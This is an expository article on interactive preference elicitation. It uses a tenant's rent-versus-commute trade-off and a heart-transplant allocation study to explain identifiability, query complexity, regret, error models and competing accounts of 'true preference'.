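# Whether Interactive Preference Elicitation Recovers a Person's True Preferences

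## What is being recovered and what counts as success

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, offering choices or watching behaviour, so that someone else can decide on that person's behalf. Software increasingly fills this role, for example by shortlisting flats or helping to set priorities on an organ waiting list. People find it hard to write down how much weight each of their goals deserves and much easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer, so the software infers these weights from many such comparisons. The person whose preferences matter is called the *principal*, and the system that asks, observes and estimates is called the *learner*.

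Whether the learner recovers the principal's true preference is partly a mathematical question and partly one about what "true preference" means. An example makes both parts easier to follow.

### The elicitation loop

Suppose a tenant's software assistant is looking for a flat. It must learn how much more monthly rent the tenant would pay to commute one minute less. The true figure is £10.70.

The assistant's prior assumptions are that the figure lies between £0 and £16 and that every minute is worth the same. It then poses a *query*, one question that usually offers two options. For example, it asks whether the tenant would rather pay £1,000 for a flat with a 40-minute commute or £1,080 for one with a 30-minute commute. The nearer flat costs an extra £8 for each minute it saves. Ten minutes are worth £107 to this tenant, so the tenant chooses the nearer flat, and the assistant updates by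 ruling out every figure below £8. The next query depends on that answer. The assistant might now ask whether the tenant would pay £120 to save ten minutes. The tenant declines, and the range shrinks to between £8 and £12. When the questions stop, the assistant decides by settling on a working figure, say £10, and applying for whichever available flat is best at that figure.

Research systems follow the same pattern with more dimensions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) uses prior information about the decision maker to set a starting region of possible preferences, and each comparison of two gambles removes part of that region. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used the process with people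 who have views on how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each query showed two hypothetical sets of results for the whole system, including deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. Participants answered about 40 queries on average, and an optimiser then used the estimated weights to design an allocation policy. Earlier studies had asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions make people judge the allocation mechanism when what matters is its results.

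Every step of the loop can fail. The tenant may care more about the fortieth minute than the tenth, which breaks a prior assumption. The tenant may also answer wrongly by mistake or adjust an answer to steer the assistant, or the figure may drift between queries. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the learner's model of how people answer and how they actually answer. Independent slips are the mildest of these problems, because the learner can repeat a question and take the majority answer. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) notes that persistent errors and changing preferences need a different model.

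### What each kind of data can fix

A *preference relation* records, for each pair of options, whether the person regards the first as at least as good as the second. Theorists usually require it to be complete (the person can rank any two options) and transitive (whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C). Both requirements can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) repeats the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last, which violates transitivity. Failures of completeness matter more for a learner. Some gaps in a person's ranking have exactly one resolution, which further thought or information would uncover, while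 others have several possible resolutions or none. A learner that requires an answer will get one in all these cases, but the answer alone does not show whether the person had a preference.

A *utility function* turns the ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. How much the numbers mean depends on which kinds of options the person has chosen between. Suppose a tenant ranks three flats A, then B, then C, and a gamble gives A with probability 60 per cent and C otherwise. The last column shows the gamble's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

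| Utility function | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | The gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Original, squared | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Original, times 10, plus 5 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 11 |

All three rows put the flats in the same order, so no choice between flats could tell the rows apart. Choices between sure outcomes determine only the order of the utilities, and any transformation that keeps that order fits equally well. This is *ordinal* equivalence. If the choice is between flat B for certain and the gamble, a tenant with the original utilities takes flat B (0.7 against 0.6), while a tenant with the squared ones takes the gamble (0.6 against 0.49). A tenant with the utilities in the third row also takes flat B (12 against 11), and would make the same choice as the first tenant for every possible gamble. If the tenant maximises expected utility, choices between *lotteries*,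 meaning options with known probabilities, determine utility up to a positive scale and an added constant. This is *cardinal* equivalence, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Frank Ramsey worked out the approach in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944.

The tenant's £10.70 is a rate of exchange between rent and commuting minutes. If utility is linear in both, the tenant's ranking of combinations of rent and minutes is enough to determine this rate, without any questions about lotteries. Multiplying the weights on rent and minutes by the same positive number changes no choice, as Zilberstein and colleagues observe of linear utilities in general, so only the ratio between the weights matters. Lotteries would be needed if the assistant had to choose between a steady commute and one that is short on most days and very long on a few.

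For a task that unfolds in steps, the counterpart of a utility function is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each move from one state to the next. A person's utility for a whole course of events is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Learners estimate such functions from three sources of data. An *answer* is a reply to a query. A *choice* is a selection that takes effect, such as signing one of two leases. *Observed behaviour* is what the person does over time, unprompted. Answers and choices carry the same information as long as people would do what they say. Behaviour generally carries less because the observer does not pick the comparisons.

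Suppose an assistant asks nothing and sees only that the tenant lives in a £1,200 flat 25 minutes from work, when the one alternative was a £1,100 flat 40 minutes away. The tenant is paying £100 to save 15 minutes, so each minute is worth at least about £6.67 to them. Watching the tenant stay put for ten more years would not rule out any value from £6.67 to £16. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even a full view of a person's best behaviour in a given environment determines the reward function only up to changes that leave the same actions best. Choices between lotteries over courses of events narrow it further, but not completely. For example, ignoring discounting, adding five points for entering a station and deducting five for leaving it changes the individual rewards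 but not the total for any complete journey, so no comparison of complete journeys could detect the change.

Counterintuitively, mistakes can add information about a person's preferences. If the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its utility advantage, as in *logit choice*, then the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in utility. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, with unlimited data, such noisy comparisons determine the value of each course of events up to an added constant, whereas error-free comparisons would only rank them. This extra information depends on the errors following exactly this pattern.

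### Identifiable, consistent and query complexity

A preference is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out all but one candidate, up to a stated equivalence such as scale. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test that depends on what the learner will use the preference for. Let f(R) be all the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the decision that R implies. Data of this kind suffice for the decision if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂. In other words, candidates that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same decision. When the test fails, further processing of the data does not help, because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, if a source lacks the information needed for some purpose, so does anything derived from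 it.

Unlike identifiability, which concerns the data, *consistency* concerns the method. An estimator is consistent if, for any margin of error, the probability that its result falls within that margin of the truth approaches one as data grow. Fitting the data is a much weaker property. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) point out that total indifference fits every possible set of choices, since a person who does not care may pick either option. A learner could therefore explain everything the tenant has said by concluding that the tenant has no preferences. To get convergence, Chambers and colleagues have to exclude preferences with broad regions of indifference from the start, among other conditions.

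A consistent learner may still need more queries than a principal has the patience to answer. *Query complexity* is the number of queries that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. Locating a single threshold like the tenant's to within an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) queries, a rate that also appears in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), so each halving of the error takes about one more query. For linear utilities over d attributes, Zilberstein and colleagues show that the number must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). If the learner can't assume linearity, and can assume only that more of a good thing never hurts, then finding the best outcome for two people jointly can require communication that grows exponentially with d. The linear assumption that every minute is worth the same can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries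 needed.

### Three standards of success

By the strictest standard, the learner succeeds if it recovers the preference, so that its estimate approaches £10.70. The second standard concerns only decisions and requires low *regret*, which is the value the principal loses because the learner acted on its estimate instead of the truth. The third is *held-out prediction*, which requires the learner to predict answers it did not learn from. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the first two standards to different professions. Economists, who belong to an "inference culture", want to know people's preferences, while engineers, who belong to a "control culture", want to act well.

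The tenant's case shows that the three differ in kind rather than degree.

Suppose the assistant estimates £14 a minute, which is badly wrong. If every nearer flat on the market costs £8 or less per minute saved, the assistant picks the same flat as it would have with the true figure, so regret is zero even though recovery has failed. The same estimate also correctly predicts the tenant's answers to four fresh questions, at £2, £4, £15 and £16 a minute. But if a flat then comes up that saves 30 minutes for £405 a month, or £13.50 a minute, the assistant takes it. Those minutes are worth £321 to the tenant, who loses £84 a month even though the assistant predicted every test answer correctly.

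An estimate can also score badly on held-out answers and still lead to little regret. An estimate of £11 gets all four answers wrong if the questions are at £10.75, £10.80, £10.85 and £10.90, yet it can never cost the tenant more than 30 pence per minute saved. The score depends heavily on which questions the tester picked, so a high score is weak evidence of low regret unless the test questions resemble the decisions the person will later face.

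A learner that knows exactly how a person ranks outcomes can still make bad decisions when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields either a loss of 10 or a win of unknown size, with equal probability. The person ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, however large the win is. But the risky action is worth −3 on average if the win is 4 and +5 if it is 20, so the learner can't identify the better action from the ranking alone.

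An assistant that decides well in one environment may not do so in another. The silent assistant that knew only "at least £6.67" would choose perfectly in a market where nearer flats cost £5 more per minute saved, but would have to guess if they cost £9 more. The problem can be worse when rewards depend on the state an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, data that determine the right decisions in one environment can leave the learned rewards essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment responds differently to the same actions. Errors may also persist if the learner's model omits something the principal cares about. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a robot with such a model keeps taking suboptimal actions, with positive probability, indefinitely. For example, if an assistant's model leaves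 out street noise, asking more precise questions about rent and travel time will do little to help a tenant who minds the noise.

The heart transplant study shows how easily the standards blur in practice. Zilberstein and colleagues prove convergence to the user's weights, a claim about recovery, assuming error-free answers. They also compare predictions, and find that none of the language-model methods they tried was more accurate than the linear utilities. Their headline result is about decisions. The current US policy achieves 0.66 of the best value attainable with hindsight, and the optimised policy achieves 0.95. But both figures are calculated using the elicited utility, so they show that the optimiser served that estimate well, not that the estimate matches what the participants want.

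### Readings of "true preference"

All three standards assume that a person has true preferences for the learner to recover. Writers on preference disagree about what makes a preference true, and this affects what a learner should count as an error.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. His later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Most people would want an assistant to act on the informed preference,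 but nobody can observe it, and Harsanyi himself calls informed preferences theoretical constructs. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reports further objections, including that a fully informed version of a person might be too different from the actual one for its wishes to be relevant, and that "complete information" cannot be specified without value judgements. Fumagalli responds by requiring only accurate information and considered judgement, both of which come in degrees.

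Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. This definition has a large practical advantage, because the learner can observe its target directly. But it also means that a person can't choose wrongly. If Ron picks the useless medicine, then by definition he prefers it. The definition also leaves out preferences about things people will never choose between. A 2008 chapter on the *principle of revealed preference* gives the example of the plans somebody might have in case he became emperor of Rome. Hausman (2012) criticises the view at length, and most economists never adopted it in Samuelson's radical form.

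On a third reading, a person's true preference is whatever they endorse on reflection. Harsanyi uses this reading when he discusses addiction. An addict may decide after careful thought to give up a drug but seldom manage to resist it. If the wish to stop is serious, for example if the addict seeks medical help, Harsanyi counts it as the real preference and the daily behaviour as a failure to act on it. However, reflection may be unreliable. Harsanyi admits that people deceive themselves into preferences they think sophisticated, and some philosophers hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, in which case a second round of reflection could produce a different preference.

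The same estimate can be correct on one reading and wrong on another. Suppose a tenant trusts an out-of-date timetable that understates long commute times, and so refuses to pay more than £8 per minute saved. The tenant's choices reveal a value of £8, but with a correct timetable it would be £10.70. An assistant that returns £8 has recovered the preference exactly on Samuelson's reading, but its estimate is £2.70 too low on Harsanyi's. To keep this ambiguity out of the mathematics, the running example assumes a tenant who is well informed and content with the figure on reflection, so £10.70 is the true value on every reading.

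## Proofs for truthful answers without errors

A principal is easiest to learn from when they answer every question truthfully, never make a mistake and keep the same preference throughout. Suppose the tenant values a minute of commuting at £10.70, and the assistant knows only that the figure lies between £0 and £16. The assistant can find it by *bisection*, always asking about the middle of the remaining range.

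| Would you pay this much per minute saved? | Answer | Range that remains | Largest possible error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any question) | | £0 to £16 | £8 |
| £8 | Yes | £8 to £16 | £4 |
| £12 | No | £8 to £12 | £2 |
| £10 | Yes | £10 to £12 | £1 |
| £11 | No | £10 to £11 | 50p |
| £10.50 | Yes | £10.50 to £11 | 25p |

After n answers the range is 16/2ⁿ pounds wide, so its midpoint is off by at most 8/2ⁿ pounds. Five answers guarantee an error of 25p or less, and ten guarantee less than a penny. The midpoint is the safest place to ask because the range halves whichever answer the tenant gives. A question at £14 would leave a range of £2 after a yes but £14 after a no.

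The speed comes from choosing the questions. If the rates were drawn at random between £0 and £16, n answers would leave a range about 32/n pounds wide on average, and narrowing it to 50p would take roughly 64 questions instead of five. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that the gap can be much larger. When the learner doesn't control which pairs of options it receives, it can predict the person's answers to further pairs from the same source after a modest number of error-free answers, which grows in proportion to the number of attributes and to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong predictions. But it may be impossible to recover the weights themselves from those answers, for example if every question is about a rate below £8 and the tenant always says yes. A learner that picks its own pairs can recover the weights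 efficiently.

### Recovering a preference of unknown shape

Bisection works because the assistant knows that only one number is missing. Chambers and colleagues do not assume this. In their model, a learner shows a person pairs of options, and the person picks exactly one from each pair, even when indifferent. The learner starts with a class of candidate preferences and, after every answer, adopts any candidate that fits all the choices so far. A candidate fits if it ranks each chosen option at least as high as the rejected one.

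Their Theorem 1 shows that this procedure's estimates converge to a single preference if the candidates are locally strict, the class of candidates is closed and the questions are exhaustive. The limit is the same whichever fitting candidates the learner adopts. If the person's choices follow a preference in the class, that preference is the limit. Convergence here means that whenever the person strictly prefers x to y, the estimates eventually rank x above y, and do the same for all pairs close enough to x and y. The theorem also assumes a technical condition on the set of options, which bundles of goods and lotteries over a fixed list of prizes satisfy. It doesn't require the person's preference to be transitive.

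A preference is *locally strict* if, whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very near x is strictly better than some option very near y. This means that a tiny change to the options can break any tie. The tenant is indifferent between a £1,000 flat 40 minutes away and a £1,107 flat 30 minutes away, but would strictly prefer either one if its rent fell by a penny. Someone who is equally happy with any room temperature between 18 and 22 degrees doesn't have a locally strict preference, because they would still be indifferent between 19 and 21 degrees if both changed slightly. Asked to choose between the two, they pick arbitrarily, and a learner could infer from a run of such picks a taste for warmth that doesn't exist. If all candidate preferences are locally strict, any two of them strictly disagree about some pair of options and about every pair close to it, so some question can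 tell them apart.

Exhaustive questioning ensures that the learner eventually asks that question. The learner must use options that come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually ask about each pair of the options it uses. If the assistant never mentioned flats more than an hour from work, the tenant's ranking of those flats could be anything. Stronger assumptions about the person relax this requirement. If the person maximises expected utility, questions about lotteries from one small region are enough, because preferences there determine preferences everywhere.

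A class is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Convergence can fail if the class is not closed.

### A wrong preference that fits every finite experiment

In a counterexample from Chambers and colleagues, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person, Bob, always prefers the larger number. The learner's class consists of all locally strict preferences. Its questions use options arbitrarily close to 0, but never 0 itself.

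For each whole number k from 2 upwards, the class contains a candidate whose utility falls linearly from 1 at option 0 to 0 at option 1/k, then rises linearly back to 1 at option 1. Among options from 1/k upwards, this candidate ranks larger options higher, as Bob does. Any finite experiment has a smallest option, so the candidate fits every answer when k is large enough.

Suppose the learner has used the options 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. The candidate with k = 10 gives them utilities of 0, 0.17, 0.44 and 0.89, which puts them in Bob's order. But it gives option 0 a utility of 1, and so ranks Bob's worst option above all four. If the learner now offers a choice between 0.02 and 0.5, Bob's answer will rule out this candidate, because it gives 0.02 a utility of 0.8. The candidate with k = 50 fits that answer too, but it also ranks option 0 above the others. However many answers Bob gives, some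 larger k will fit them all.

As k grows, the dip moves towards 0 and the candidates converge to a preference that ranks all the other numbers correctly but treats 0 as equally good as each of them. The estimates therefore converge to the wrong limit. This limit isn't locally strict, because it treats 0 and 0.9 as equally good, and no small change to the two options makes the first strictly better. The class therefore isn't closed, since a sequence of candidates inside it converges to a preference outside it.

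Offering Bob the option 0 would rule out this family of candidates, but the underlying problem would remain. Chambers and colleagues show that, for any true preference and any growing list of questions, some sequence of locally strict preferences fits all the answers and still converges to total indifference.

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an early version of the same paper, shows that if two continuous preferences agree on a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every other option, they agree everywhere. A learner that had all infinitely many answers would therefore know Bob's preference exactly. But estimates that fit any finite number of answers, however large, can still drift towards total indifference. So even though the preference is identifiable, it isn't safe to adopt just any estimate that fits the answers so far.

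The remedy is to shrink the class, for example by requiring *monotonicity*, which means that more of every good is always strictly better. The V-shaped candidates violate this because their utility falls between 0 and 1/k. Together with a weak form of transitivity, monotonicity over bundles of goods makes the class closed and its members locally strict. It also lets the learner use each answer to infer the answers to many questions it never asked. The tenant chose a £1,080 flat 30 minutes away over a £1,000 flat 40 minutes away. If they like low rents and short commutes, they must also prefer a £1,070 flat 28 minutes away to a £1,010 flat 42 minutes away. The class of expected-utility preferences also has both properties, once the learner excludes total indifference.

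Monotonicity doesn't always hold, because it requires an order that everybody accepts. The early version points out that people competing for places at different schools don't agree on which school is better.

Even where Theorem 1 applies, the limit of the estimates can lack properties that every estimate has. A sequence of transitive preferences can converge to one that is not transitive, unless the learner also bounds how steeply utility may rise or fall. Utility functions are harder to recover than preferences. Every sequence of preferences that fit the answers converges, but the utility functions that represent them may not converge unless the learner chooses them carefully.

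### The number of answers

Theorem 1 guarantees convergence but doesn't bound how long it takes, and its proof shows why. The proof uses the set of candidates that fit the first n answers, which can only shrink as new answers arrive. At least one candidate stays in every set because the class is closed, and no second one does because some question would have distinguished the two. The learner's choices from these sets must therefore approach the one remaining candidate. The proof doesn't limit how slowly the sets shrink.

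A learner that assumes only that people like more of everything at least as much as less may need a prohibitive number of answers. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for outcomes described by profiles of scores on several attributes. Every profile has length one as a vector, so a higher score on one attribute requires a lower score on another. With six attributes, there are 20 profiles that score equally on half of the attributes and zero on the rest, and with twenty attributes there are 184,756. A person might find any collection of these profiles acceptable, with a utility of 1, and every other profile unacceptable, with a utility of 0. All such preferences satisfy the learner's assumption, so the learner cannot infer from one acceptable profile whether another is acceptable.

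To maximise the total utility of two such people, a learner has to find out whether their collections overlap. Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that this requires communication proportional to the number of items that might be in the collections, and here that number grows exponentially with d. A comparison with three possible answers conveys less than 1.6 bits, so the number of queries must grow exponentially too.

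A single person's preferences can be just as difficult to learn. If the person finds exactly one of the 184,756 profiles acceptable, every comparison ends in a tie until the learner happens to show that profile, which could take about 92,000 queries.

These are worst-case results. The bound applies to finding an exact optimum, and the all-or-nothing utilities have jumps that the continuity requirement of Chambers and colleagues rules out. People with smoother tastes may be much easier to learn from, but a learner that assumes only monotonicity can't rely on tastes being smoother.

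Linear utilities avoid the explosion because d weights describe the whole preference. They still require a minimum number of queries, which Zilberstein and colleagues derive by counting. The space of possible weights can hold on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) vectors that are so far apart that no single estimate can be accurate to within ε for two of them. If each query has three possible answers (the first, the second or "too close to call"), then Q queries can produce at most 3^Q different records of answers. If there are fewer records than vectors, two vectors must share a record, and the learner returns the same estimate for both, which is too inaccurate for at least one of them. Hence 3^Q must be at least of the order of (1/ε)^(d−1), and Q must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

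Bisection achieves this order for the tenant, whose problem has two attributes and one unknown rate of exchange. For more attributes, the algorithm of Ge and colleagues comes close, with a bound of order d log(d/ε). Zilberstein and colleagues call this algorithm attribute-wise binary search.

### Cutting planes, sieving and a hybrid

Zilberstein and colleagues developed three methods of their own for linear utilities, for use in their heart transplant study.

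Their *cutting-plane* method extends the idea of a shrinking range to d dimensions. The learner starts with the region of all non-negative weight vectors whose entries sum to one, and keeps only the part that agrees with every answer so far. If the person prefers profile x to profile y, the learner removes every weight vector that gives y the higher utility, which cuts off everything on one side of a plane. To choose the next query, it computes the region's analytic centre, a point well away from all of the region's walls. It then constructs two profiles that would have equal utility if the centre were the true weight vector, so that either answer cuts through the centre. It aims the cut across the direction of greatest uncertainty, which it estimates from the region's shape around the centre.

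In one dimension, halving the range also halves the largest possible error. In several dimensions, a learner can discard most of the weight vectors and still have two left that are far apart, so the largest possible error may barely shrink. Similarly, repeatedly slicing a square cake lengthwise leaves a thin piece as long as the original cake. Zilberstein and colleagues report that their method can stall in this way when the target accuracy is high, and they give no upper limit on the number of queries it may need.

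*Iterative sieving* has a limit. The idea comes from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), which proves that a learner who doesn't know the weights of n elements can find the best subset in a given family with on the order of n² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even for problems where computing the answer may take exponential time.

Zilberstein and colleagues adapt it by searching among outcomes instead of weights. A person's favourite among all profiles of length one points in exactly the direction of their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. The learner begins with a finite grid of profiles fine enough that every possible profile has a close neighbour on it. In each round, the learner draws a random sample from the grid, has the person sort it through pairwise comparisons, and removes every grid profile that the sorted order proves is no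 better than the sample's top-ranked profile.

The learner can make these removals without further queries. Suppose each profile consists of a score for closeness and a score for cheapness (ignoring the requirement that profiles have length one). The person prefers A, which scores 6 and 2, to B, which scores 3 and 4, so three points of closeness are worth at least two points of cheapness to them. A third profile, C, scores 0 and 6. Choosing C over A would mean giving up six points of closeness for four of cheapness, which is double the same exchange. A is therefore at least as good as C for this person, and the learner can drop C without asking.

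A sample on the order of d log(1/ε) profiles is enough to remove, on average, at least half of those remaining. The grid has on the order of (1/ε)^d profiles, so the number of rounds is also on the order of d log(1/ε). Multiplying the number of rounds by the queries needed for each sort gives an expected total of at most the order of d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) queries. For the heart study's six attributes and ε = 0.05, with all constants set to one and natural logarithms, this sieving bound is about 930, while the theoretical minimum, d log(1/ε), is about 18. These figures illustrate the gap between the two and are not estimates of an interview's length.

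The *hybrid* starts with a fixed number T of cutting-plane queries (30 in the heart study) and stops there if the region is already small enough. Otherwise it continues with sieving, but also removes any profile that no weight vector consistent with the answers so far would rank above the current winner. This extra rule needs no queries and can only speed up the removals, so the hybrid's bound is the sieving bound plus T. Attribute-wise binary search has a better bound, but Zilberstein and colleagues chose the hybrid because it handled wrong answers better in their simulations.

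| Method for linear utilities | Limit on queries, known in advance | Evidence of accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-wise binary search | Order of d log(d/ε) | Proof that the error is at most ε |
| Cutting planes | None | Diameter of the remaining region |
| Iterative sieving | Order of d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), on average | Proof that the error is at most ε |
| Hybrid | The sieving limit plus T, on average | The diameter if it stops early, otherwise the proof |

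### Guarantees in advance and certificates afterwards

An advance guarantee covers every principal the assumptions allow. Before asking anything, the assistant can promise that ten answers will locate the tenant's figure to within a penny, whatever the figure is. A certificate covers one interview that has already taken place. If five answers have narrowed the tenant's figure to between £10.50 and £11, the assistant can certify that the midpoint is at most 25p out.

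Bisection provides both a certificate of accuracy and an advance bound on the number of questions, because every answer shrinks the range by the same factor. The cutting-plane method provides only the certificate. If it stops with a region of diameter ε or less, the true weights lie in that region, so any point the learner picks from it is within ε of them. But nobody can say beforehand when, or whether, the region will become that small.

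The guarantee helps people decide whether to begin an interview, since few would start one that might run to hundreds of questions. The learner may stop once it has the certificate, which can happen much sooner than the guarantee suggests. One participant in the heart study finished after 17 queries. The sieving limit is also an average over the learner's random samples, so an individual interview can exceed it.

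### Stopping when the decision is good enough

All these methods aim to recover the weights, but much of that effort may be unnecessary if the learner has only one decision to make. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) argues that the effect on the decision should guide how much a system asks. Its method keeps the set of utility functions that agree with the answers so far. For each option, it calculates the *maximum regret*, which is the most the person could lose by taking that option instead of the best one, under any utility function in the set. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and asks more questions only if that regret is still too high.

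Suppose three flats are available, and the assistant has learned from asking the tenant about £8 and £12 that the tenant values a minute at between the two.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Maximum regret per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 40 minutes | £50 |
| B | £1,080 | 30 minutes | £10 |
| C | £1,190 | 20 minutes | £30 |

Flat C costs £11 more than flat B for each minute it saves. If a minute is worth £12, a tenant who takes B loses £10 a month, and if it is worth £8, a tenant who takes C loses £30. The assistant recommends B and can stop asking questions if a possible loss of £10 is acceptable, even though its range for the value of a minute is still £4 wide.

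If it isn't acceptable, the choice of the next question matters. Bisection would ask about £10. The tenant would say yes, and B's maximum regret would still be £10, because a value of £12 would still be possible. If the question were about £11 instead, the tenant would say no, and B would certainly be the best of the three.

Boutilier and colleagues compare two strategies for choosing questions. One asks about whichever part of the utility function is most uncertain. It has the best theoretical guarantees because it reduces uncertainty evenly across the function. The other asks only about the parts that affect the regret of the current recommendation, and it worked much better in their experiments. Wang and Boutilier also use minimax regret in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, arguing that utility functions are often too large and complex to elicit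 in full.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, extend the idea by planning a whole set of questions around the final recommendation. They note that surveys usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people. Their method looks for the questions that lead to the best recommendation even if the answers are as uninformative as possible. The best questions also depend on whether the learner wants to minimise worst-case regret or maximise worst-case utility.

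The saving has a drawback when the options change, as Zilberstein and colleagues point out for organ allocation, where the feasible policies change with donor supply and clinical practice. A small regret for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does.

They also show that minimizing regret and recovering the weights are equivalent if the set of options is rich enough. When the options include every profile of length one and the weights also have length one, the regret of an estimate equals half the square of its distance from the true weights. Reducing the maximum regret to ε²/2 is then the same as recovering the weights to within ε. Minimax regret needs fewer questions than recovering the weights only because real menus contain fewer options. Like the cutting-plane method, it gives a certificate when it stops but no limit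 on how many queries it will need.

### What the proofs assume

All of these results assume that the person already ranks any two outcomes the learner might show, including outcomes that nobody could bring about. They also assume that this ranking doesn't change during the questioning, and that the person reports it without trying to influence what the learner does next.

A single mistaken answer can make the result wrong without being detected. Suppose the tenant mistakenly says no to £8 and then answers truthfully. The assistant asks about £4, £6, £7 and £7.50, gets a yes each time and ends with a range from £7.50 to £8. This range is as narrow as the correct one, and no two answers contradict each other, but the true figure is £2.70 above it. Bisection never asks again about amounts it has ruled out, so it can't discover the mistake. Chambers and colleagues have separate theorems for people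 who make random errors.

Zilberstein and colleagues allow for small errors by assuming that every answer is correct to within a utility of δ. Sieving can magnify these errors. The argument for dropping profile C used the same answer twice, so it doubled any error in that answer. If the learner limits the total weight it gives to earlier answers in any one argument to B, then a profile it removes can be better than the winner by at most Bδ, plus a small tolerance. But with that limit the learner may remove fewer profiles in each round, so the original bound on the number of queries no longer automatically applies.

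The class of utilities matters as much as the accuracy of the answers. Suppose cutting the commute from 40 minutes to 30 is worth £10.70 a minute to the tenant, but cutting it from 30 to 20 is worth only £6 a minute. If all five bisection questions are about the first ten-minute cut, the answers fit a constant rate perfectly. The assistant would then pay £90 a month to save the next ten minutes, which are worth only £60 to the tenant.

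If the learner uses a broader class of candidates that includes non-linear preferences, then under Theorem 1 its estimates converge to the tenant's actual preference, which shows that the constant rate was wrong. The early version of the paper contains a related result for monotone preferences. Under suitable conditions on the set of options, either the answers eventually rule out every candidate, or the set of candidates that fit them shrinks towards a single preference. But learning with a class broad enough to expose a false assumption may take far more answers than anyone will give.

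Boutilier and colleagues use a class between these extremes, in which utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes. The value of a parking space, for example, can depend on the length of the commute. As long as the groups stay small, the number of unknown values grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but someone must tell the learner which attributes belong together before it asks the first question.

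## Proofs for answers with random errors

One wrong answer is enough to ruin a bisection, and the learner can't detect it from the answers. The kind of errors the principal makes determines whether the learner can guard against them. Most proofs assume one of four models of these errors.

In the simplest model, every answer has the same probability of being wrong, below one half, regardless of the question or what happened before. In a *margin* model, like the one Zilberstein and colleagues use, errors occur only when the utilities of the two options differ by at most δ. Under logit choice, the chance of an error falls smoothly as the gap in utility widens. The last model has no probabilities, only a limit of k wrong answers, which can come anywhere in the sequence. Mathematicians call this the *Rényi-Ulam game*, a version of twenty questions in which the person answering may lie up to a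 set number of times.

The models make quite different predictions about the tenant, who values a minute of commuting at £10.70.

| Error model | Wrong answer at £8 a minute | Wrong answer at £10.50 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate of 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Margin of £1 a minute | Never | Any answer is possible |
| Logit choice (β = 0.5 per pound) | 21% | 48% |
| At most one lie | Possible, once | Possible, once |

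The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. Here it means that the odds of a yes are e^(0.5 × (10.70 − price)).

### A limited number of lies

If the tenant gives at most one wrong answer, the assistant can repeat each of its five bisection questions until two answers agree. This takes ten answers, or eleven if one is wrong.

No method can guarantee success with fewer than nine questions. The five questions locate the figure in one of 32 ranges, each 50p wide. If the assistant asks q questions, the lie can be in any one of the q answers or in none, so each range can produce q + 1 different records of answers. No two ranges can share a record, and there are only 2^q records, so 32(q + 1) can't exceed 2^q. This rules out eight questions, because 288 is more than 256, but not nine, because 320 is less than 512.

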